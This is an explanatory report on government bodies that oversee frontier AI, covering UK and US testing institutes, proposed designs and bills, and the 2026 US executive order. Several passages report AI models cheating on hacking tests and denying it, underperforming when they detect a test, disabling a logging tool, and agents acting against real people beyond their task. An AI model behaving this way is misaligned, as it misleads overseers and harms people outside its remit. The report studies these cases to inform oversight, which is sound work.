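# Expert oversight bodies for powerful AI: specialist departments, liaisons and a synthesising office

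## What is an expert oversight body for AI, and what is it meant to do?

An expert oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) is a government unit, or a linked set of units, that monitors the most powerful AI systems and reports what it learns to decision makers. Its staff are specialists in subjects such as computer security, infectious disease and the inner workings of AI models. They test the systems, follow the research and talk to the companies, so that ministers hear of dangers while there is still time to act. Britain and the United States had both built parts of such a body by December 2026. People who study these bodies disagree about whether they can prevent surprises, and about whether specialists who each know one part of the subject can together see the whole of it.

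### What developers know and governments do not

Such a body oversees frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering a chemistry question or carrying out a long plan on a computer. Membership of the frontier changes every few months, which makes rules hard to draft. The US executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with this by having the director of the National Security Agency designate "covered frontier models" according to their scores on a classified test of hacking ability. This definition is narrower than the ordinary one, since it would exclude a model with alarming skill in biology but middling skill in hacking.

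The few companies that develop these models know things about them that nobody else does. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers often do not disclose the data they trained a model on, the safety problems they found during development, or the results of their own tests. Leading developers also run internal models more capable than any they have released. An outsider cannot get this information by building a copy, because training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

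A government can wait and examine the product any customer can buy, or it can ask the developer for access before release. Britain and the United States have both asked for early access, which developers grant voluntarily, so it can lapse. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. According to press reports, the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the responsible minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models again, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

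### How an evaluation yields evidence

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a typical example. The testers built a simulated corporate network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. They gave Mythos Preview ten attempts. It finished three and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, an older one, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so the pass rate alone would not have shown how close it came.

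The testers noted that their network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but that they could not say how it would perform against a well-defended one.

Eight months later the institute had a partial answer from a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which had modern protections and no planted route in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test was flawed because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position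 than the designers intended. The result is good evidence of a jump between model generations, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a real company with a security team on shift.

A reassuring test result is harder to interpret than an alarming one. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested. Testers may also fail to find a danger only because they lacked time, access or the right question. A laboratory is not enough, because someone in government has to decide how much weight to give a result and what else to consider alongside it.

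### One finding, from the laboratory to the minister's desk

The fullest version of an expert oversight body has three parts. Specialist departments are each responsible for one kind of risk or one function. Liaisons carry information between departments, other agencies and developers. A synthesising office combines the departments' findings into one assessment and delivers it. The case below is invented and its oversight body is a composite; real proposals include only some of these parts.

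Suppose the cyber department is testing an unreleased model against a simulated water company. Earlier models could break into the office computers but never reached the pump controls. This one reaches them in four runs out of ten. The head of the department, a security specialist, can vouch for that result, but she does not know when the developer will release the model or how many real water companies resemble the simulation.

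The developer liaison takes the result to the company's safety staff and learns that a newer version succeeds in seven runs out of ten and that the company plans to release it in five weeks. A second liaison, who deals with other agencies, gives the water regulator a version of the finding with the attack method removed. An engineer there recognises the pump controller, which about a third of the country's water companies use. Replacing its software takes three months because each plant has to schedule a shutdown. Meanwhile, the department that studies model behaviour has a note from an unrelated test in which the same model switched off a logging tool that was slowing it down, but nobody there has had any reason to connect it with water systems.

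An analyst in the synthesising office compares these facts. Release is five weeks away and the repair takes thirteen, so even if every company starts tomorrow, a product on general sale will be able to reach the pumps for about eight weeks. The logging note might make things worse, since plant operators rely on logs to spot intruders. The analyst asks the cyber department to repeat its test with logging switched on, and the effect is weaker than feared. The office then writes two pages covering the eight-week gap, its confidence in each fact, the behaviour department's dissent about the logs, and the date each possible response stops being useful.

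The head of the office briefs the minister, who decides whether to ask the developer to hold the release, tell the water companies to disconnect their controllers from their office networks, or accept the risk.

The laboratory result (four runs in ten), the commercial date (five weeks) and the maintenance schedule (three months) amounted to a warning only in combination. Conditions in the example are also favourable to the design, since everybody answers their messages and the engineer identifies the right controller.

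A shorter version of this process has already happened. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the security of the Zero Energy network before the tests. When the results came out, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, published advice telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. The finding passed quickly from testers to advisers to the public, but both agencies work on computer security, so nobody had to combine different kinds of expertise.

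### Three kinds of surprise

A strategic surprise is a development that decision makers did not expect and that leaves them too little time to respond well. Many unexpected developments in AI are not strategic surprises, because there is time to adjust to them. Surprises also come from different sources, which affects who can foresee them.

One kind is an unexpected capability: a model can do something that officials thought was years away. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking task, measured in human expert time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two new models then substantially beat both trends. An official preparing for an eightfold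 increase, or three doublings, would have had 24 months under the first estimate and about 14 under the second. Even an institute whose job is to watch this trend had to shorten its estimate that much in one revision, but without its measurements nobody would have known to revise the plan.

An unexpected use of AI can surprise governments even when the capability is public knowledge. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, cite the spread of facial recognition through private firms such as Clearview AI, and of deepfakes, which are convincingly altered videos. Both caught governments off guard, although the underlying techniques had been in development for well over a decade. A testing laboratory would have been of limited help. Police forces and fraud investigators are more likely to notice a new use first, which is one reason for having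 liaisons.

The third kind is unexpected behaviour by the system itself. A British ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), raised the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that all five models the AI Security Institute examined had cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. In August 2026 the institute disclosed a more serious case, in which AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task, during a hacking evaluation. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*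 (2026).

Neither episode was a strategic surprise, since the institute had time to stop and repair its procedures. But the August incident began inside the body that was supposed to be watching. Incidents can also begin inside a developer, before there is any product for outsiders to test. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development. An oversight body that sees only finished models will miss these early risks.

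### Monitoring, licensing and emergency teams

Monitoring means collecting information and reporting it. Licensing means a developer needs an authority's permission to build or release a model, and the authority can refuse. People often blur the two in public argument, but existing bodies have mostly kept to monitoring. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not designate any system "safe". The US order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners, but it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

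The drawback of this arrangement is that an office can find a danger and have no power to stop it. However, developers may speak more freely to people who cannot block their products. A government that might later want stronger powers needs monitoring first. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that any state hoping to halt, slow or merely steer AI development must be able to monitor the training of models within its borders. A government can do this for years without committing itself to license anything.

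Instead of keeping a permanent body, a government could call in experts when something goes wrong. Whittlestone and Clark considered this too slow, and added that many of the developments such a group would study become visible only to someone who is already monitoring continuously. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) similarly points out that US government agencies need time to hire, vet and train people for their own use of AI. She nevertheless recommends preparing "emergency teams" of experts for secondment, in case a crisis pushes the government into adopting AI in a hurry. Such teams could also reinforce an oversight body, but a newly assembled team on its own would lack earlier results, which makes it hard to tell whether current ones are unusual.

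### Where the idea came from

Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of the developer Anthropic published their paper in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was an early argument for a standing government function of this kind. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They proposed that governments track research publications, scores on standard tests, harms from systems already in use, and the computing power that companies devote to training. Tracking computing power could give early warning, since for some kinds of model more computing power leads fairly predictably to more capability.

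They were less definite about how to organise the work. Governments could give existing teams extra money, create a new department, or set up a network of experts in government and universities with a central team "coordinating and synthesizing". That central team is an early version of the synthesising office. They also saw that the plan could fail if a government created a "measurement body" with no real connection to the officials who make policy. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small projects that met a need some official already had.

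The paper assumed that governments would examine what was commercially available and, apart from some confidential exchange about security threats, seek no more access than an ordinary customer has. That looked reasonable in 2021, but it looks much less so now that the most capable models spend time inside the companies before anyone else can use them.

Britain acted first, forming a taskforce in April 2023 and turning it into the AI Safety Institute that November, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The founding paper called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". It also promised to pass findings to a Central AI Risk Function elsewhere in the science ministry, a modest version of the link that Whittlestone and Clark had worried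 about. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in early 2025 and moved it to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute now defines its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is easier to achieve than minimising surprise.

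The United States has its own testing centre in the Commerce Department, known since 2026 as CAISSI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that ministries, courts and regulators maintain a "capability intelligence" function to detect when new kinds of harm become plausible. This resembles what Whittlestone and Clark proposed, but the work is spread over many institutions, with no central office to combine their findings.

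## What designs have been proposed?

Since 2024, American consultants, think tanks and members of Congress have published designs for an expert oversight body. Most build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department testing centre now called CAISSI. The designers agree that the government should test frontier models, hire people who can interpret the results and get warnings to senior officials. They disagree about which experts should be grouped together, and most don't say clearly who would combine the experts' findings.

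### Gladstone AI's plan: an observatory first, a regulator later

The consultancy Gladstone AI wrote an early and very ambitious plan for the US State Department, which did not adopt its views. Gladstone spent thirteen months on the plan and spoke to more than two hundred people in governments, industry and AI safety groups. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) argued that frontier AI threatened national security because somebody could turn it into a weapon or its developers could lose control of it.

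They propose that, within one to three years, the executive branch create an AI Observatory to keep the government up to date on the field and an interagency task force to coordinate temporary safeguards. After four years or more, Congress would add a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to make rules and grant licences. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* described the Observatory as a centre for threat evaluation, analysis and information sharing, which would make it partly a laboratory and partly a synthesising office.

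The plan also called for an indications and warning framework, a method intelligence agencies use to list in advance the signs that would precede a feared event and then watch for them. Harris and colleagues grouped the framework with staff training and contingency planning, in a separate strand of work from the Observatory. The people listing the signs could therefore work apart from the people watching for them, though the plan allowed existing offices to take on some of the new functions.

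Its most original idea was to measure the margin of safety in time. An "AI breakout timeline" is how long an actor would need to train a system from scratch to equal the current best. Contingency planners would work out how much notice they needed, and the regulator would set its limits to provide at least that much. The worked example aimed for eighteen months to match GPT-4, which is now far behind the frontier, so the figure is more dated than the method. Later designs mostly specify how often a body reports, but not how much notice the recipients need.

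### CAISI+: one centre with a direct line to the president

The most detailed plan for a single body is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by one of its policy fellows. It would expand CAISI, which had a budget of about $10 million a year in mid-2025, into a much larger centre called CAISI+. The new centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

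CAISI+ would have three directorates. The evaluations directorate would test models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as deceiving people or seeking power. The emergency response directorate would produce rapid assessments when a severe threat appeared. The research directorate would work on making models reliable and controllable, and would fund others to do the same.

By statute, the director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security decisions. The director would have four ways to raise an alarm:

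- put an assessment into the President's Daily Brief, the daily intelligence summary;
- call an emergency meeting of the NSC's committees of cabinet members or their deputies;
- contact the national security adviser directly;
- issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the NSC's emergency channels.

This directly addresses Whittlestone and Clark's worry about a measurement body cut off from policy, but it places a heavy burden on one official, CAISI's director. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, so the director would have to bypass two superiors to summon cabinet secretaries. If the finding that prompted the summons later came to nothing, the director would find it much harder to summon them again.

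The staffing plan does not fully match the directorates. Technical research, including evaluations, takes 40–60% of the staff. Security operations, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), take 25–35%. Support functions take 15–20%, and policy and strategy 10–15%. Emergency response has a directorate but no separate share of the staff. The policy and strategy staff have to cover leadership, risk assessment, coordination with other agencies and international liaison. The memo gives a figure of 80 to 150 technical staff. If they made up three quarters of the total, about 11 to 30 people would do all four jobs. Most of the money and people would go into producing findings, leaving few people to connect them.

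The evaluations directorate would also need a secure computing facility, which would take years to prepare. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The memo therefore proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist a hostile state. It cites an estimate that the facility would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 used to train one large 2024 model. Less sensitive tests could run at the Energy Department's laboratories. Construction of the secure facility would begin only 12 to 18 months into the programme, and without it CAISI+ could not safely hold any developer's weights.

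Coordination with other agencies is the weakest part of the design. The memo promises "clear interagency coordination" with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and schedules written agreements between agencies for months six to twelve. It does not specify which agency must send what, how quickly, or who decides when two disagree. Inside the centre, "CAISI+ leadership" would coordinate the directorates, so the managers who hire the staff and defend the budget would also have to do the synthesis.

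In the invented water company case, the cyber result would reach the White House quickly, but the three-month repair time, which made that result a warning, would get there only if one of the unwritten agreements happened to cover the water regulator.

The memo is more specific about checking whether the centre works. Congress would authorise it for five years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, would review it after three, and the National Academies would judge its science. The memo leaves legal powers for the White House to study, including a subpoena-backed system for reporting incidents, like the one used by the board that investigates transport accidents.

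### Two foresight hubs, or a White House working group

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's agenda, proposed its design in response to a missed forecast. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) pointed out that AI's demand for electricity was predictable by 2022 at the latest, because the computing power behind leading models was rising along a steady curve. A small office extending that curve could have given the government years to remove obstacles to new power supply. The example makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because he chose it in hindsight and the trend was smooth. Steady trends can also break, as happened when two new models departed from the curve the AI Security Institute was following for hacking ability.

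Mahmood proposed two "hubs" of foresight. One is CAISI, with $50 million to $100 million a year. The other is the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, created in 2025 to anticipate how adversaries might turn new technology into weapons. The bureau reportedly has five divisions, covering cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space and threat assessment.

CAISI would help other agencies with technical work, give companies a single point of contact, set standards and run a "frontier analysis unit". The unit would come close to being a synthesising office. It would receive confidential reports that companies submitted voluntarily, help decide what intelligence agencies should collect on foreign AI projects, and analyse the results. Every quarter it would send a report with a classified annex to the national security adviser, the director of national intelligence,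 cabinet secretaries and leaders of the relevant congressional committees. But the report would cover the state of AI development and international competition, so disturbing test results about an American model's behaviour might not naturally belong in it.

Mahmood wanted the State Department's bureau to have channels of influence like CAISI's, but he did not describe an office that would combine the two hubs' findings. The same cabinet secretaries could therefore receive two reports and have to reconcile them themselves.

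In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The paper recommended making CAISI the government's interagency lead for AI risks. It also recommended a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House's science office. The group would report regularly to Congress. It would probably also do the synthesis, since it would bring the agencies together and write for readers outside them.

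That gives the subject three leaders: CAISI, the NSC and OSTP. They might share the work sensibly in a quiet month, but during an incident every agency would need to know whom to call. Egan and colleagues proposed regular exercises in which officials, companies and nonprofits would rehearse a response, which could expose a muddled chain of command fairly cheaply. They also proposed a formal review after each real incident and a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed.

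### What the bills in Congress would set up

Bills tend to be more specific than think tank papers because they have to name offices, deadlines and penalties. The clearest example is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate that December. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

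The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it before release and send in the results. An under secretary would then have up to 90 days to review the results and could forbid the release. Anyone who knowingly defied the order would face up to ten years in prison. The bill authorised $50 million and allowed 50 appointments outside normal civil service rules.

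Its most useful provision would require eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services, to each lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. No other design reviewed here guarantees staff from other agencies. Agencies might not send their best people, and the people they send might not be able to get answers from their home agencies, but it is easier to hold a named official to account than to enforce a promise to coordinate.

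The same bill's required evaluations could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They would not have covered the cheating that Britain's AI Security Institute found unless it bore on one of those risks. The under secretary would also have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks", but only every two years. At the institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow more than thirtyfold between two such studies, compared with a little over half between Mahmood's quarterly reports.

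A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took the opposite approach to scope. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the bill would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. The programme would also help Congress assess superintelligence and loss of human oversight, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket. Participating developers would receive the programme's formal test reports.

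WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that proposals multiplied in 2026, particularly after AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, that summer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI, the testing centre, a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. A summary from Trahan's office shows that the draft put CAISI in the same title as frontier AI governance. Two separate bills now cover those subjects.

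One proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It would establish the centre within NIST for five years, with $20 million a year and no regulatory power. The centre could hire up to 15 experts under special pay rules. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* promises better coordination across government and industry. In the bill's text, this mostly means that the director must consult a list of agencies, which would not be obliged to reply, and that the commerce secretary must report to Congress on the consultations each year. Two other provisions have more force. The director would get a seat in every White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the NSC and OSTP.

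The other is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each of the largest developers would hire a private, licensed verification organisation, which would have access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, which the Romney bill does not cover.

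If Congress passed both bills as written, the Commerce Department would have two under secretaries dealing with frontier AI. One would oversee the testing centre through NIST, and the other would license the verifiers and receive reports of safety incidents. The centre's assessments could go directly to the White House, while a verifier's warning would go to the commerce secretary. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act gives the centre no role in assessing that warning. The centre's bill would also bar any government from using information supplied by a company to regulate that company's related activities. That might prevent the commerce secretary from relying on some of the centre's best evidence when issuing an emergency order.

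Some legislators would prefer a new department. PolicyRisk's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a bill by Representative Luz Rivas for a department to coordinate federal AI policy and set common standards. The GAO would have 180 days to report on duplication, so the bill at least aims to identify existing overlap before adding to it.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill that would ban superintelligence and require federal approval before companies deployed advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by scientists, would monitor frontier systems throughout their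 life cycle.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that advanced development would stop until the department had all its staff and had written its safety rules. Underfunding by Congress would therefore prolong the pause, even if no one had decided to extend it, and so would trouble recruiting. Mahmood puts the highest federal salary at about $250,000 and the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry at more than $500,000.

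None of these bills has become law. Congress also divides responsibility for AI, much as the agencies do. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their leader in the House had not ruled out a select panel on AI. But some of the lawmakers about to take over existing committees did not want to lose authority to such a panel and were pressing colleagues to reject it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if an oversight body produced a single assessment, there could be no one committee responsible for receiving it.

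### The main designs compared

| Design | Mandate | Departments | Links to other agencies | Who combines findings | Who hears the warning | Powers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | Weaponised or uncontrolled AI | Observatory and task force, later a regulator | Task force and working groups | Probably the Observatory | Executive branch | Monitoring and interim safeguards, later licensing | No figure in the executive summary |
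| U.S. Senate, review office, 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | One office with experts in several fields | Staff on loan from eight agencies | Under secretary | Commerce secretary and Congress | Can forbid release | $50 million |
| Federation of American Scientists, CAISI+ | Large-scale AI risks | Evaluations, emergency response, research | Agreements with contents undecided | Centre's leadership | President and NSC | Can warn and call meetings | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million for setup |
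| Egan and colleagues, 2025 | National security risks | CAISI as the technical centre | Working group led by NSC and OSTP | Probably the working group | White House and Congress | Voluntary access, with a compulsory plan in reserve | More money for CAISI |
| Mahmood, 2026 | Foresight for security and competition | Hubs at Commerce and State | CAISI helps coordinate, method unspecified | Each hub separately | Cabinet, intelligence chief, committee leaders | Reporting and voluntary access | $50–100 million a year for CAISI |
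| U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, 2026 | Security risks and foreign competition | One centre | Duty to consult, seat in White House talks | Centre's director | NSC and OSTP | None over developers | $20 million a year |
| Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Private verifiers, panels by type of risk | Reports to federal and state attorneys general | Probably the under secretary | Commerce secretary, within 72 hours | Emergency suspension | Developers hire the verifiers |

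None of these designs clearly provides for staff whose only job is to combine findings. The Observatory and Mahmood's frontier analysis unit come closest, but both would have other work.

### Dividing experts by risk, by function or by agency

Whoever sets up an oversight body must decide which experts share an office. People in the same office exchange a lot of information without anyone arranging it, but someone has to think to send information to another office. Each way of dividing the work therefore risks losing a different kind of finding.

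A body might be divided *by risk*, with one department for cyber attacks, one for biology and one for loss of control. The Romney bill has elements of this design, since it required expertise in biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics as well as AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the under secretary form expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, though only to advise on licensing verifiers.

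Under this arrangement, somebody is responsible for each danger from start to finish. A biologist who has followed three generations of models knows whether a new result is alarming, and has an obvious counterpart in the health department. Ministers also tend to ask about specific dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a virus.

In this design, the findings most likely to be overlooked are those that belong to one department but matter to another. Suppose the biology department reports that a model cannot plan the production of a dangerous virus. The loss-of-control department has found that the same model deliberately does badly when it recognises a test, as some models have done in experiments, but has filed this as a result about loss of control. The biologists' result may be worthless, and they have no reason to ask. There is also no department for a danger that is missing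 from the list.

CAISI+ would be divided by function, with separate units for evaluation, emergency response and research. This helps when equipment is scarce, since one testing team can run biology and hacking tests on the same secure computers. Because that team tests everything, it is also well placed to notice when a model has improved in all areas. An emergency unit with no other duties has time to practise.

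This division is likely to miss slow trends. Three successive models might score 30, 38 and 46 on a test of laboratory planning, where a score of 60 would trigger an emergency assessment. The evaluators would correctly report three results below the threshold, the emergency directorate would have no reason to act, and the researchers might be working on something else. Yet at that pace, the second model after these would score 62. A head of biology would be expected to notice the trend, but this structure may not have one. CAISI+ could reduce the problem by appointing a lead for each risk within its evaluations directorate, which would amount to dividing by risk one level down.

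Some designs organise oversight *by agency*, as Mahmood's hubs do. According to Congress Docket, a Senate bill would similarly create a committee on artificial general intelligence inside the Defense Department, made up of the department's senior officials. The argument for this design is that agencies already have secure buildings, cleared staff and legal access to secrets. For example, testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires information that few people may see, so it makes sense to run the test where those people work.

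Mahmood gives an example of what gets lost. Chinese companies have copied the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. He argues that intelligence agencies have the authority to watch and disrupt these companies, but little clear motivation to do so and few regular contacts with the victims. CAISI has the contacts but cannot run intelligence operations. Evidence of the copying can therefore stay with a company or with CAISI while the agency that could act on it is busy with other work. Mahmood proposes making CAISI the industry's "front door" and letting it help coordinate a response. Companies' complaints would then reach government, but he does not say what CAISI should do if an intelligence agency gives them low priority.

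The FRONTIER Act would also divide oversight by company, since a verifier would see inside only the developers that hire it. Verifiers would probably get much deeper access than a visiting government tester, but they could miss patterns that span the industry. If models at two companies began evading their controls in the same unusual way, each verifier might record only a minor local fault. The under secretary is the obvious person to notice the pattern, but the sponsors' summary does not mention a duty to compare reports from different companies.

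For a body whose main job is to warn, dividing departments by risk looks like the best starting point, because it makes a named person responsible for each danger. The team that studies how models behave should probably be an exception and serve every other department, since only it can tell them whether a model behaved deceptively in their tests. The Romney bill's loan of staff and a single shared laboratory would both fit easily into this structure. Someone would still have to read everything the departments produced, and in most of these designs that person already has another job.

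## How has the United States divided the work?

The United States has given the job of reading everything to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who already oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Since October 2026 he has also led the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary White House task force on AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI of every kind. Several agencies do the specialist work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, judges how well models can hack. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, runs unclassified tests of models' hacking, biological and chemical skills. The Treasury hosts an office that collects reports of software flaws and helps fix them.

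The administration set up most of these arrangements between June and December 2026, largely because new models had become so good at hacking. As a result, it is much clearer who is responsible for handling a hacking result than a biological one.

### Before 2026: one institute in the chair

The previous administration tried a more centralised arrangement. President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, made the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the main point of contact for developers. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) dates the memorandum to October 2024. A month later the institute formed and chaired a joint group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. In principle, this gave specialists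 from different agencies, such as a biologist and a computer security specialist, a regular place to compare results on the same model.

The presidency changed hands two months later, before anyone could tell whether the idea worked. In 2025 the commerce secretary announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI (NIST, 2025). President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. The two AI directives he signed that month do not mention TRAINS, and neither does CAISI's published list of functions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group still meets.

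### Executive Order 14409: from a secret score to early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to build the classified hacking test and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who advises the president on computer security.

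A developer can ask the government during development whether a model will qualify. Under the Federal Register text, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, pointed out that a company that declines the programme still cannot refuse the label.

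The label imposes no obligations on the developer. The developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release can come later. For example, a developer might give the government access on 1 March, give banks and power companies access on 31 March, and sell the model to everyone in May. The government and the developer choose the partners together, but the order sets no criteria for choosing them.

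Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, hours before a planned signing ceremony. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the cut to 30 days because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. The shorter period makes companies more likely to volunteer, but it also means testers have to finish in the time the company was already going to take.

The administration finished the detailed framework by early August and kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. The clearest public evidence that the process is running is a September statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive". About two weeks earlier, the NSA's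 deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said the agency wanted access to all the models, but he did not name any participating company (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the White House told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. These models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, which is a reason to give them lower priority. However, after a bad test result, a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

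The government also has compulsory tools outside the framework. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company complied by switching them off for all customers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explained that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and was based on export control rules. Developers are presumably aware of the shutdown when they decide whether to volunteer a model.

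### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Its staff receive reports of flaws, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which repairs matter most and help distribute the patches. They also try to stop several organisations from scanning the same software at once. This is a sensible response to models that find flaws faster than people can fix them, because the engineers who write the repairs are then short of time.

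The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA support the clearinghouse and that open-source software providers take part. According to CyberScoop, it was already receiving reports and ranking patches when the White House announced it.

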